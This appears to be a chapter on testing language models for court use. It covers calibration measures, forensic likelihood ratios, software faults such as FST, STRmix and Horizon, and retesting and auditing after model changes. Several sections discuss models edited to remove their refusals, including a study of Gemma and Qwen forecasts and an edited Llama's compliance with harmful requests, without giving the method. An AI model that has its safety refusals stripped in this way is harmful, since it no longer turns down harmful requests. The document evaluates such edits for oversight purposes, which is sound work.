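A model that rarely invents facts can still mislead a court by stating more confidence than its accuracy justifies. An edit can worsen a model's calibration in this way without changing its answers. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 messages, half from each of two people, and knows who wrote each one. She asks the unmodified and modified models to name the author of each message and state a confidence. Both get the same 850 right, so accuracy is 85% for both and there are no flips. The unmodified model states a confidence of 0.85 every time, and the modified model states 0.96. Anyone who relies on the modified model's figure will expect 40 errors, when there are actually 150.

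### Three measures

Expected calibration error is the most common measure in machine learning. The tester sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten of them, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

calibration error = Σ (n_k / n) × |share right in bin k − average confidence in bin k|

Here n_k is the number of answers in bin k and n is the total. In the example the calibration error is 0 for the unmodified model and 0.11 for the modified one. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) explains that a low calibration error matters legally because an institution can then set a threshold for human review and know roughly what error rate to expect above and below it.

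A low calibration error doesn't make a model's confidence useful. The unmodified model scores a perfect 0 by saying 0.85 every time, which gives the analyst no idea which messages to check. The Brier score also rewards a model for telling its good answers from its bad ones:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (c − y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. The unmodified model scores 0.128 and the modified one 0.140. A hypothetical third model states 0.99 on 800 messages and gets 792 right, and states 0.29 on the other 200 and gets 58 right. It has the same accuracy of 85% and the same calibration error of 0, but its Brier score is 0.049, and the analyst can tell from the stated confidence which 200 messages to read herself.

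Forensic scientists who report likelihood ratios use the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr. van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, give the formula:

Cllr = ½ × [ (1/N₁) Σ log₂(1 + 1/LR) + (1/N₂) Σ log₂(1 + LR) ]

The first sum covers the N₁ test cases in which the first hypothesis is true, and the second covers the N₂ cases in which the alternative is true. A perfect system scores 0, and one that always reports a ratio of 1 scores 1. The penalty grows with the strength of a misleading result. It is 1.6 for a ratio of 2 in favour of the wrong hypothesis and 6.7 for a ratio of 100.

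Cllr can also be calculated for the message example. With equal numbers of messages from the two people, a confidence of 0.96 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 24 (0.96 / 0.04). If each model is equally accurate on both people's messages, Cllr is 0.61 for the unmodified model and 0.75 for the modified one. An algorithm can then adjust the likelihood ratios to minimize Cllr on the test data while keeping them in the same order. The remaining Cllr reflects imperfect discrimination between the hypotheses, and the reduction reflects poor calibration. For the modified model, these are 0.61 and 0.14, so the edit worsened only calibration. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) attributes about 30% of Cllr to poor calibration in a real system for comparing glass, compared with about 70% in an earlier system.

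An expert who uses a modified model to attribute messages should expect to be asked for its Cllr, because *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) calls Cllr the established standard for that kind of evidence. DNA analysts have been slower to adopt it. Van Lierop and colleagues reviewed 136 publications on automated systems, up to October 2022. Of these, 80 reported Cllr, but none of those 80 were about DNA. One possible reason is that clean DNA samples separate people so well that every Cllr would be close to 0.

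There is no general pass mark. In speaker recognition alone, published values range from 0.0002 to 0.98, and van Lierop and colleagues suspect that the choice of test data explains more of this variation than the quality of the systems does. A modified model's score therefore means little unless the court can compare it with the unmodified model's score on the same test.

### Looking for overstated likelihood ratios

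A reported ratio of 1,000 is well calibrated if the program gives that value 1,000 times as often when the first hypothesis is true as when the second is. Researchers can check this in a validation study with known contributors and non-contributors, but not from a single case.

The simplest check, Turing's rule, uses only non-contributors: at most one in x of them should get a ratio of x or more. *Are low LRs reliable?* found that STRmix stayed well below this limit and took that as strong evidence that its low ratios are reliable. The evidence is weaker than that, because a program can meet the limit and still give ratios that are too high. Suppose a program gives a ratio of 10 to 1% of non-contributors and 2% of contributors. The limit allows 10% of non-contributors, so the program easily meets it. But the result is only twice as common among contributors, so the ratio should be 2.

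*Testing for calibration discrepancy of reported likelihood ratios in forensic science* (Hannig and Iyer, 2021) uses both true matches and non-matches. It divides the reported ratios into ranges, such as 100 to 1,000. For each range, it compares the share of true matches that fall in it with the share expected from the non-matches if the ratios were right. The gap shows how far the system overstates or understates the evidence in that range, and a confidence interval shows how much of the gap could be due to chance.

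One calibration test examined a system that compares car paint. The system was very good at distinguishing samples from the same car and samples from different cars, but a reported likelihood ratio of 12,000 overstated the evidence by a factor of between 1,000 and 100,000. The correct ratio might be 12, or the evidence might even point slightly the other way. A system for comparing inks was close to correct. A fingerprint system overstated the evidence when it reported ratios between 1/100 and 10,000, and there were too few data to judge it outside that range.

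An earlier NIST paper, *Are reported likelihood ratios well calibrated?* by Hannig, Riman and colleagues, applied a version of the test to two unnamed DNA programs. One program seemed to overstate the evidence more and more as its ratios rose above 1, and the other overstated it by a little less than a factor of 10. This was a short illustration with two- and three-person mixtures, and Hannig and colleagues stress that this method cannot establish the calibration of very large ratios, because non-contributors almost never produce them. A language model that claims to be 99.9% sure presents the same difficulty, since supporting the claim takes about 3,000 error-free answers at that level of confidence.

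### How training affects a model's confidence

A tester can measure a language model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, if they are accessible, or by asking it for a percentage. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), the probabilities are generally well calibrated after a model's initial training on text, but later training to follow instructions makes them less so. The percentages a model states may then be more reliable, but they tend to be too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 models and found them overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones.

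*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning made models overconfident in languages with little training text, even though the fine-tuning data included none of those languages and the models performed no better in them. A court that fine-tunes a model on German summaries therefore has to check the model's calibration in every language the court uses.

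*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the models it studied had a fairly accurate internal estimate of whether they were right, but that the internal pattern behind their stated confidence was almost unrelated to that estimate, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. This suggests that an edit might change a model's stated confidence without changing its internal estimate.

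### 21,600 forecasts from Warsaw

Fafuła has produced the most direct evidence on whether removing refusals affects a model's confidence. He runs a non-commercial simulator of an investment fund, in which language models discuss shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange. For the study, he saved the analysts' briefs and debates on 60 companies over 18 weeks in 2026. Models playing a research director then had to forecast whether each share would rise or fall, state a confidence between 0 and 1, and write one sentence of doubt about their decision.

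A Gemma 4 model and a Qwen3 model made forecasts before and after refusal removal, so there were four models in all. Each made five forecasts per company per week, for a total of 21,600. The unmodified models never refused, so any difference between the versions was a side effect of the removal.

| Effect of refusal removal | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in forecasts of a rise (95% interval) | +12.2 points (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 points (5.0 to 9.7) |
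| Change in mean stated confidence (95% interval) | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) |
| Words of uncertainty per 100 words of doubt | 3.68 before, 2.73 after | 3.46 before, 1.29 after |
| Concessions such as "although" per 100 words | 0.79 before, 2.18 after | 1.29 before, 2.28 after |

Both versions of each model received the same evidence, and the modified versions were more optimistic even in weeks when the market fell, so the market's overall rise during the period does not explain the difference. The modified models also followed the required format every time, which suggests that the edit had not simply broken them, although the modified Gemma was somewhat vaguer about what would change its answer.

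Fafuła did not calculate a calibration error, but the edit clearly made Qwen's calibration worse. None of the four models forecast better than a coin toss, and Qwen almost never stated a confidence of 0.60 or less even before the edit, which raised its already excessive confidence by 0.109. Gemma became very slightly less overconfident. The same person had edited both models, apparently by the same method, so a proponent can't predict even the direction of the change from the kind of edit.

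Fafuła registered three hypotheses before collecting the data. Only the first, that the modified models would forecast more rises, was confirmed without qualification. The second was that they would make fewer forecasts with a confidence of 0.45 or less, but hardly any model ever went that low. When he raised the threshold to 0.60 after seeing the data, Gemma's share of low-confidence forecasts rose from 16% to 30%, the opposite of his prediction. The third was that words of doubt would become rarer. He had promised to fix the list of words in advance but did so only afterwards, so he downgraded the result to exploratory. The choice of list matters, because if concessions count as doubt, Gemma expressed more doubt after the edit.

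Fafuła also caught two faults unrelated to refusal removal. The first was in a pilot study, where different programs had compressed the original and modified models, and the modified one seemed to have stopped expressing doubt. That finding partly reversed with uncompressed files, as Gemma's low-confidence forecasts show. The second was in the modified Gemma's download, where an outdated message-formatting template garbled the instructions. He discovered this by fingerprinting every file and checking how many text fragments each model had received. He discarded the whole run and repeated it with the original template.

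A court's technicians can repeat that audit in a day or so, and they should do it before they believe any difference between two models, good or bad. The findings need more caution because they come from a draft by one independent researcher, who tested edits by a single author who has not fully published the procedure. The models played one role, in Polish, on a task far from law. The draft is good evidence that removing refusals can shift a model's confidence, but not of how far it would shift on a criminal file.

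### "Clearly" and "probably"

Judges usually see a model's confidence in words, not as a number such as 0.96. They read that a message "clearly" refers to a payment, or that the appellant "probably" knew of the deadline. Fafuła's results show that these words need their own test, because the modified Gemma gave slightly lower confidence scores but used fewer words of uncertainty.

Courts already have trouble with verbal scales. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* found that the likelihood ratios it measured were modest compared with the phrases examiners attach to them, and that organisations had adopted their scales without published validation. It suggests that the very large ratios common in DNA work may have influenced the wording. It also cites a statistical scale on which a ratio of 30 to 100 is "very strong" evidence, whereas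 a ratio of 4,143 is only "moderate support" on the scale for DNA in US laboratories.

A tester can avoid arguing about what "probably" means by counting how often the statements containing it are right. Suppose the two models in the message example answer in sentences instead of numbers:

| Wording | Unmodified model: right / total | Modified model: right / total |
|---|---|---|
| "Clearly", or no qualification | 564 / 600 (94%) | 740 / 850 (87%) |
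| "Probably" | 240 / 300 (80%) | 93 / 120 (78%) |
| "Possibly" | 46 / 100 (46%) | 17 / 30 (57%) |
| All answers | 850 / 1,000 (85%) | 850 / 1,000 (85%) |

An analyst who rechecks only the hedged answers would miss 36 errors with the unmodified model and 110 with the modified one. Most readers will take plain statements as certain, so these statements belong in the first row, and telling a model to stop expressing confidence does not solve the problem.

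### Recalibrating a modified model

Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor accuracy. If a modified model is right 85% of the time when it states a probability of 0.96, the software around it can show the clerk 0.85 instead. Forensic scientists make a similar correction. *In the context of forensic casework, are there meaningful metrics* (Morrison, 2021) recommends passing a system's raw output through a second, much simpler model that converts it into calibrated likelihood ratios. The expert fits this second model on one set of cases with known answers and tests the result on another.

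Morrison argues that once an expert has properly calibrated a system, the usual measures of calibration mostly pick up chance differences between the calibration data and the test data. He says the court should instead ask whether the conversion model was appropriate and whether the data resembled the case. In one case he describes, the disputed recordings were of people with West Yorkshire accents in a noisy car, but the calibration data were clean recordings of people with standard southern accents. If the test data have the same fault, no calibration score will reveal it. The argument is convincing for systems that have already been recalibrated, and Morrison limits it to those. A model whose refusals have just been removed has not been recalibrated, so its calibration error still needs measuring.

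Recalibration also has limits. Morrison warns in *Bi-Gaussianized calibration of likelihood ratios* that the standard conversion method can leave results far from perfectly calibrated, and proposes another. No conversion can add information, so if the modified model assigns 0.96 to everything, the corrected display will show 0.85 for everything.

Further training might improve calibration more than correcting the displayed figure does. Li and Wu (2025), in *ConfTuner*, fine-tuned models with a penalty based on the same principle as the Brier score, which improved the calibration of their stated confidence on a range of reasoning tasks. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, trained a small Qwen model on 10,000 legal questions to copy the probabilities of a "decision model", which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The result was well calibrated, and the training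 took about 90 minutes on one graphics card. But further training changes the weights again, so the proponent would have to repeat the tests of accuracy and honesty. Correcting the displayed figure is the better first choice for a court because it leaves the model's answers unchanged.

### A test on legal questions

Legal questions with known answers are already available. Demir's study used CaseHOLD, a data set of 5,314 questions from American opinions, in which models had to choose which of five holdings a court had cited a case for. Demir replaced the correct holding in 1,670 of the questions and added the option "none of these". The six ordinary language models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. Demir did not ask these models how confident they were in the main test, so a court that uses the test would have to add that question.

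John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave three chatbots 60 problems in Indian contract law and counted the wrong verdicts that came with a confidence of 9 or 10 out of 10. These made up 6.7% of ChatGPT's answers, 15.0% of Perplexity's and 31.7% of Meta AI's. The researchers told the chatbots to answer as a senior jurist, which may have encouraged confidence, and 60 problems is a small test. The measure is still good for a court because a busy clerk is least likely to check for errors in answers given with high confidence.

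A court's own test needs questions from its files, each with one checkable answer. The tester might ask whether the court upheld the conviction on the second count, which of two witnesses mentioned a knife, or which of five holdings a cited ruling supports, with "none of these" correct about a third of the time. The files should be recent and unpublished. Public sets such as CaseHOLD are useful for a trial run.

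Both models should answer each question twice under the court's normal settings, once with a percentage and once in ordinary sentences, because asking for a number may change how the rest of the answer is worded. The tester compares the models on the questions that both answered and counts abstentions separately, as part of the honesty test. The tester can use about a third of the rulings to recalibrate the modified model, if necessary, and keeps the rest for the final test. All the questions about one ruling must stay in the same group.

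*Confidential Guardian* (2025) suggests that an auditor might allow a calibration error of 0.01 to 0.03. But with 1,000 answers spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an error of about 0.03 by chance, and reducing that chance error to 0.01 would take about 9,000 answers. A simpler measure is the average confidence minus the share of right answers. With 1,000 independent answers and 85% accuracy, its 95% interval is about 2 percentage points either way, so a court could reasonably require the whole interval to lie within 5 points of zero. Overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones can cancel out in this measure, so the court should also compare the two models' Brier scores question by question and set a limit on confident errors.

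A court should also require a separate calibration result for the passages that the unmodified model refused. If the modified model assigns 0.95 confidence to its answers on abuse cases but is right 80% of the time, recalibrating it mainly on ordinary judgments would barely reduce that gap.

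## Faults found in use and testing again after a change

Tests of a modified model cover one version, and someone will eventually update or compress the model or reword its instructions. New York City's crime laboratory changed a DNA program after validating it, and defence lawyers learned of the change only when an expert read the code years later.

### The Forensic Statistical Tool

New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner wrote its own probabilistic genotyping program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which a state commission approved in 2010. According to the investigative news organisation ProPublica, the laboratory used it in about 1,350 criminal cases from 2011 until 2017. For more than five years, defence teams asked without success to have an expert examine the code. In July 2016, a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ruled in *United States v. Johnson* that the code was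 relevant to a *Daubert* hearing. ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code* reports that she also issued a protective order to keep the code confidential.

The defence's expert was Nathaniel Adams, who later gave the declaration in Pickett's case. His result differed from the one in the laboratory's validation study, according to Wright State University's *Wright State computer science student playing key role in DNA software debate* (2018). The code contained a function that discarded data under certain circumstances. Clarkson University's *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System* describes the function as contrary to the method the laboratory had set out in testimony and peer-reviewed papers.

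A DNA profile records a person's variants at several places in the genome, called loci. FST calculated a likelihood ratio for each locus and multiplied the ratios together. The hidden function left out a locus when the variants found there made up nearly all of those in the population, which had the same effect as giving it a ratio of 1. Suppose the other loci give an innocent man a combined ratio of 50, and the omitted locus would have given 0.2. The correct ratio is 10, but the program reports 50, making the evidence against him look five times as strong as it should.

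The laboratory stood by its program, and there is a reasonable argument for leaving out such a locus, because a sample that contains almost every common variant there usually gives little information about who contributed. But Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019), in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, measured the effect on samples from the laboratory's own validation study. The function discarded data in 104 of 439 samples (23.7%) and skewed the results towards including people whose DNA was not there. The researchers included Adams and two lawyers from the Legal Aid Society, which represents defendants, so they were not neutral. The 23.7% also does not show how many real cases had a misleading result. However, others can check the work, because Caproni lifted her order in late 2017 and ProPublica published the code.

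Christopher Flood, a defence lawyer quoted in ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab’s Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*, said that everyone named in an FST report "now gets to find out to what extent that was inaccurate." In *People v. Williams* (2020), New York's highest court ruled that a trial judge should have held a Frye hearing before admitting FST results.

Adams, Lorenz and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of Post-Validation Modifications to Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)*, call the changes to the program "seemingly minor". The laboratory could have checked this without a code review by rerunning the validation samples it had and comparing the new results with the old ones. The new function affected nearly one sample in four, so the comparison would have exposed the change.

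### Coding errors in Queensland

In March 2015 the *Courier Mail*, an Australian newspaper, reported that a coding error in the genotyping software STRmix had affected 60 criminal cases in Queensland. The laboratory had issued new likelihood ratios in 24 of them. Several briefs in Pickett's case cited the report as evidence that genotyping software can produce false results in court.

STRmix disputes most of that. It says the laboratory's own analysts noticed the fault while using the program, and the laboratory amended all 24 statements before the cases reached court. The changes were minor, and some of the new statements gave the same ratio as the old ones, partly because Australian laboratories report anything above 100 billion as 100 billion. The figure did not change in the murder case that the newspaper featured. A review of more than 20,000 cases in South Australia and New Zealand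 found only 22 in which the fault had any effect.

The developer is defending its product, but its figures are specific, and the newspaper itself noted that the two ratios in the murder case appeared to be the same. If the fault affects 22 cases in 20,000, a validation study of 300 randomly chosen samples has about a 72% chance of missing it.

STRmix's developers found eight other faults themselves, often while validating a new version, though earlier versions had the same faults. Comparing versions can therefore reveal errors in the old one. If a court compares a new model with its predecessor and the new one is right where the old one was wrong, someone should look up the files on which the old one was used.

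### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The Queensland laboratory corrected its statements when its analysts reported a fault. The British Post Office received complaints about its Horizon accounting system but prosecuted sub-postmasters, who ran its branches and were contractually responsible for their accounts. Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, showed shortfalls that did not exist. Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage* reports an average of six convictions a year before Horizon and a 766% increase afterwards, which would be about 52 a year. A High Court case that ended in December 2019 established that computer errors had caused shortfalls, and the government later overturned hundreds of convictions.

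A change in English law had made these prosecutions easier. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred computer-produced documents from evidence unless the party offering them showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the contents. According to the Law Gazette, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that the section "serves no useful purpose". The Post Office had told the commission that the requirement was "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint".

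Parliament repealed the section, and since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that a defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may not have been functioning correctly, and the prosecution must then prove that it was. Sub-postmasters could rarely rebut the presumption, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of Horizon's faults.

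The government asked for evidence on the rule between January and April 2025. In a House of Lords debate on February 11, 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The minister, Baroness Levitt, accepted that the presumption can be an enormous obstacle for defendants, but she thought the amendment too broad because it would cover text messages and medical records and might bring the criminal courts to a standstill. According to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Bill*, she saw a stronger case for a rule limited to convictions based solely or mainly on computer evidence. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment. When the Lords returned to the subject on March 10, a peer complained that the "absurdity" of the presumption remained and asked the minister to pursue the matter through the rules of criminal and civil procedure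 (Parallel Parliament).

The government wants any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not evidence that a device merely captures. The reform would then cover a language model's translation of a defendant's messages but not the messages themselves, which seems right. The government would also leave out breathalyser readouts, which seems harder to justify because a breath tester calculates its result. In *State v. Chun*, the court ordered a correction to the program that performed this calculation.

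Restoring section 69 would not be enough for language models. A model that invents a date may still be "operating properly" in the section's sense, because nothing has broken. Probable Futures, a research project on AI in criminal justice, calls both the old section and the presumption outdated for systems whose outputs are uncertain. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, has suggested requiring evidence of reliability through assurance, regular review and disclosure of technical standards. That suits a modified model better, because reviewers can check how often the model is wrong and whether anyone has changed it. Levitt told the Lords that the government was evaluating the Law Society's suggestion, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom contributions* (2026).

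### What laboratory standards require after a change

Forensic laboratories already have rules for software changes. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires a laboratory to authorise, document and validate changes to its data-handling software, including configuration changes, before using them. The laboratory must also determine the effect of any change to a validated method, and validate the method again if the change affects the original validation.

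The FBI's Quality Assurance Standards, which apply to laboratories in the US national DNA database system, require a new validation after a major revision to software that interprets DNA data or calculates statistics. This validation includes regression testing, in which the laboratory reruns earlier test cases to check that the program still handles them correctly. After a minor revision, which does not affect the analysis, interpretation or statistics, the laboratory must at least test that the software functions. SWGDAM, a working group of DNA scientists that advises the FBI, similarly requires validation before use in its guidelines for probabilistic genotyping if a change may affect interpretation.

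Somebody has to classify the change before testing its effects, and that person will often be the one who made it and expects it to be harmless. A programmer who regarded FST's data-dropping function as a technicality could have called it minor in good faith. Guesses about language models are even less reliable, because nobody can tell from the weights which answers a change will affect. A quick comparison should therefore come first, and its result should decide whether the change counts as major.

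### Which changes to a model require new tests

A full retest repeats the honesty and calibration tests and has people grade the model's answers about new passages. A partial retest takes much less work. The court's technicians give the old and new versions the same saved set of questions, each with one checkable answer, and count the answers that changed. The set should include unanswerable questions and material that the unmodified model refused. A clerk then checks a sample of the new version's summaries and translations. Checking 100 of them at ten minutes each takes about 17 hours.

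| Change | Test before use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new edit to remove refusals | Full | Two edits of the same Llama model differed by 27 points in compliance with harmful requests |
| A new base version from the developer | Full, with the new unmodified model as the comparison | Any of the weights may differ, and the same editing method may have other side effects |
| Compression | Partial, then full if too many answers flip | It changes the weights, and some schemes flip more than a tenth of the answers |
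| New serving software or hardware | Partial | Rounding differences flip a few answers, and a fault in the software can affect many more |
| A new chat template | Full if the model receives different text | The template wraps every message, so a mistake in it can affect every answer |
| New standing instructions | Partial for all tasks, full for those the new wording concerns | One sentence can change refusals, and may change how the model expresses doubt |

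Serving software loads the weights and passes messages to the model. It is the item most likely to change without anyone deciding that it should, because technicians install security updates. They can't always wait for a test before installing one, but they can run the partial test the same day and keep the old version ready. For a new template, they can first compare the exact text that reaches the model under the old and new versions. If the text is identical across a varied set of conversations, no further test is necessary.

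The limit on acceptable flips should be set before the test starts. A reasonable baseline is how often the old version gives different answers when the technicians run it twice. If that happens on 1.3% of answers and the new version's answers differ from the old one's on 1.5%, the change has probably done little. If they differ on 9%, the court needs a full retest, even if the total score has stayed the same. A small number of flips is also a problem if nearly all of them are breakages or if they all concern the same kind of case.

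Comparing each version only with the one before it can hide a gradual decline. Suppose a court accepts any update that loses less than 2 points of accuracy, and five updates in a row each lose 1.5. Every update passes, but the model has lost 7.5 points. Drug trials can have the same problem, which researchers call biocreep, when each new drug is slightly worse than the one it replaces. The court should therefore keep the version it first validated and compare every update with both that version and the previous one.

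The saved questions also become less useful over time, because an editor may tune the next version on the ones the last version failed. Keeping some questions hidden from the editor and replacing part of the set each year limits the problem.

### A Canadian tool outside the laboratory

A model can also perform worse in use than in testing when nobody has changed it, because real files differ from test files. Maura Grossman, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, co-directs a Canadian project to build a free tool that helps courts recognise AI-generated evidence. The tool combines several detection algorithms, which vote on whether an item is fake. In *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is ‘challenging’* (The Canadian Press, October 30, 2026), Grossman said it was proving hard to make the tool as effective in the real world as it seems in the laboratory. She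 had tried it twice in real situations, and both times the algorithms disagreed too much to be useful.

Two attempts are far too few to estimate an error rate, and the report does not say what the items were. But Grossman's explanation is plausible. Social media sites compress an image and usually strip out the data about its origin, and the file can change again each time someone forwards it. The original has often disappeared by the time of a lawsuit. Similar problems arise when a language model is given a badly scanned statement, or a screenshot of messages in which text-recognition software has confused two names. A validation study that uses clean text from the court's database will miss these errors, so the test files should go through the same scanning and conversion as real ones.

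The tool's failure was at least visible, because the user knows there is no reliable answer when its algorithms disagree. A language model given the same damaged file may write a fluent paragraph that gives no sign of the problem.

### Error reports, reviewers and logs

Reports from clerks are the cheapest way to monitor a model, but they include only the errors that clerks notice. Suppose a court has 7,500 summaries a year, 3% contain a serious error, and clerks notice and report one in ten of those errors. The technicians receive about 22 reports. If they assume those are all the serious errors, they will estimate an error rate of 0.3% instead of 3%. A sudden rise in reports after an update is still a useful warning, but a fall may mean either that the model has improved or that the clerks have stopped checking.

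People miss a language model's errors partly because the errors look like correct output. Some faults in STRmix were found because they produced unusual results, but an invented date has the same format as a real one, and the sentence around it is usually grammatical and plausible. A clerk reading a model's summary would have to look up the date to find the mistake, and after a hundred correct summaries she has little reason to do so. Omissions are even harder to notice, because nothing in the summary shows what was left out.

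A fault report is useful only if someone investigates it. Lord Beamish, who campaigned for the sub-postmasters, told the Lords about June Tooby, a postmistress who defended herself in a case over Capture, the accounting software that preceded Horizon. By his account in Westminster Brief, she told the judge that the computer was wrong and explained why, but the judge dismissed the idea out of hand. A court that relies on its clerks to find errors should have someone other than the model's supplier investigate each report and record the outcome.

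The court can plant mistakes to measure how many its reviewers catch. A technician alters a detail in 50 summaries, gives them to clerks with their ordinary work, and restores the correct text before anyone relies on them. If the clerks catch 30, their detection rate is about 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 74%. If they also reported 12 real errors in the same batch, it probably contained about 20. This works only if the planted mistakes are about as hard to spot as the real ones, so the technician should copy the kinds of error found in validation.

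A random audit does not depend on clerks noticing errors. A qualified person who checks five randomly chosen summaries a week against the full rulings will check 260 a year, which takes about 43 hours. If all 260 are correct, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1.1%. The sample should include a fixed share of violent and sexual cases, because a purely random one may contain few. The court can also run the unmodified model in the background on the same requests to find the passages it would have refused. This takes some extra computing, but it also lets the court keep comparing the two models on real work.

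For any of this to help with past cases, the court needs a log of each request and answer, with the date, the model's file fingerprint, the serving software version, the template and the standing instructions. The log will contain confidential material and perhaps traces of a judge's deliberations, so it needs the same protection as the case file. The log alone cannot show whether an answer was right, but if an audit finds that one version of the model sometimes reported the opposite outcome of an appeal, clerks can use the log to find that version's summaries and check them against the rulings. Where a judge relied on a wrong summary, the court can decide whether the parties need to know.
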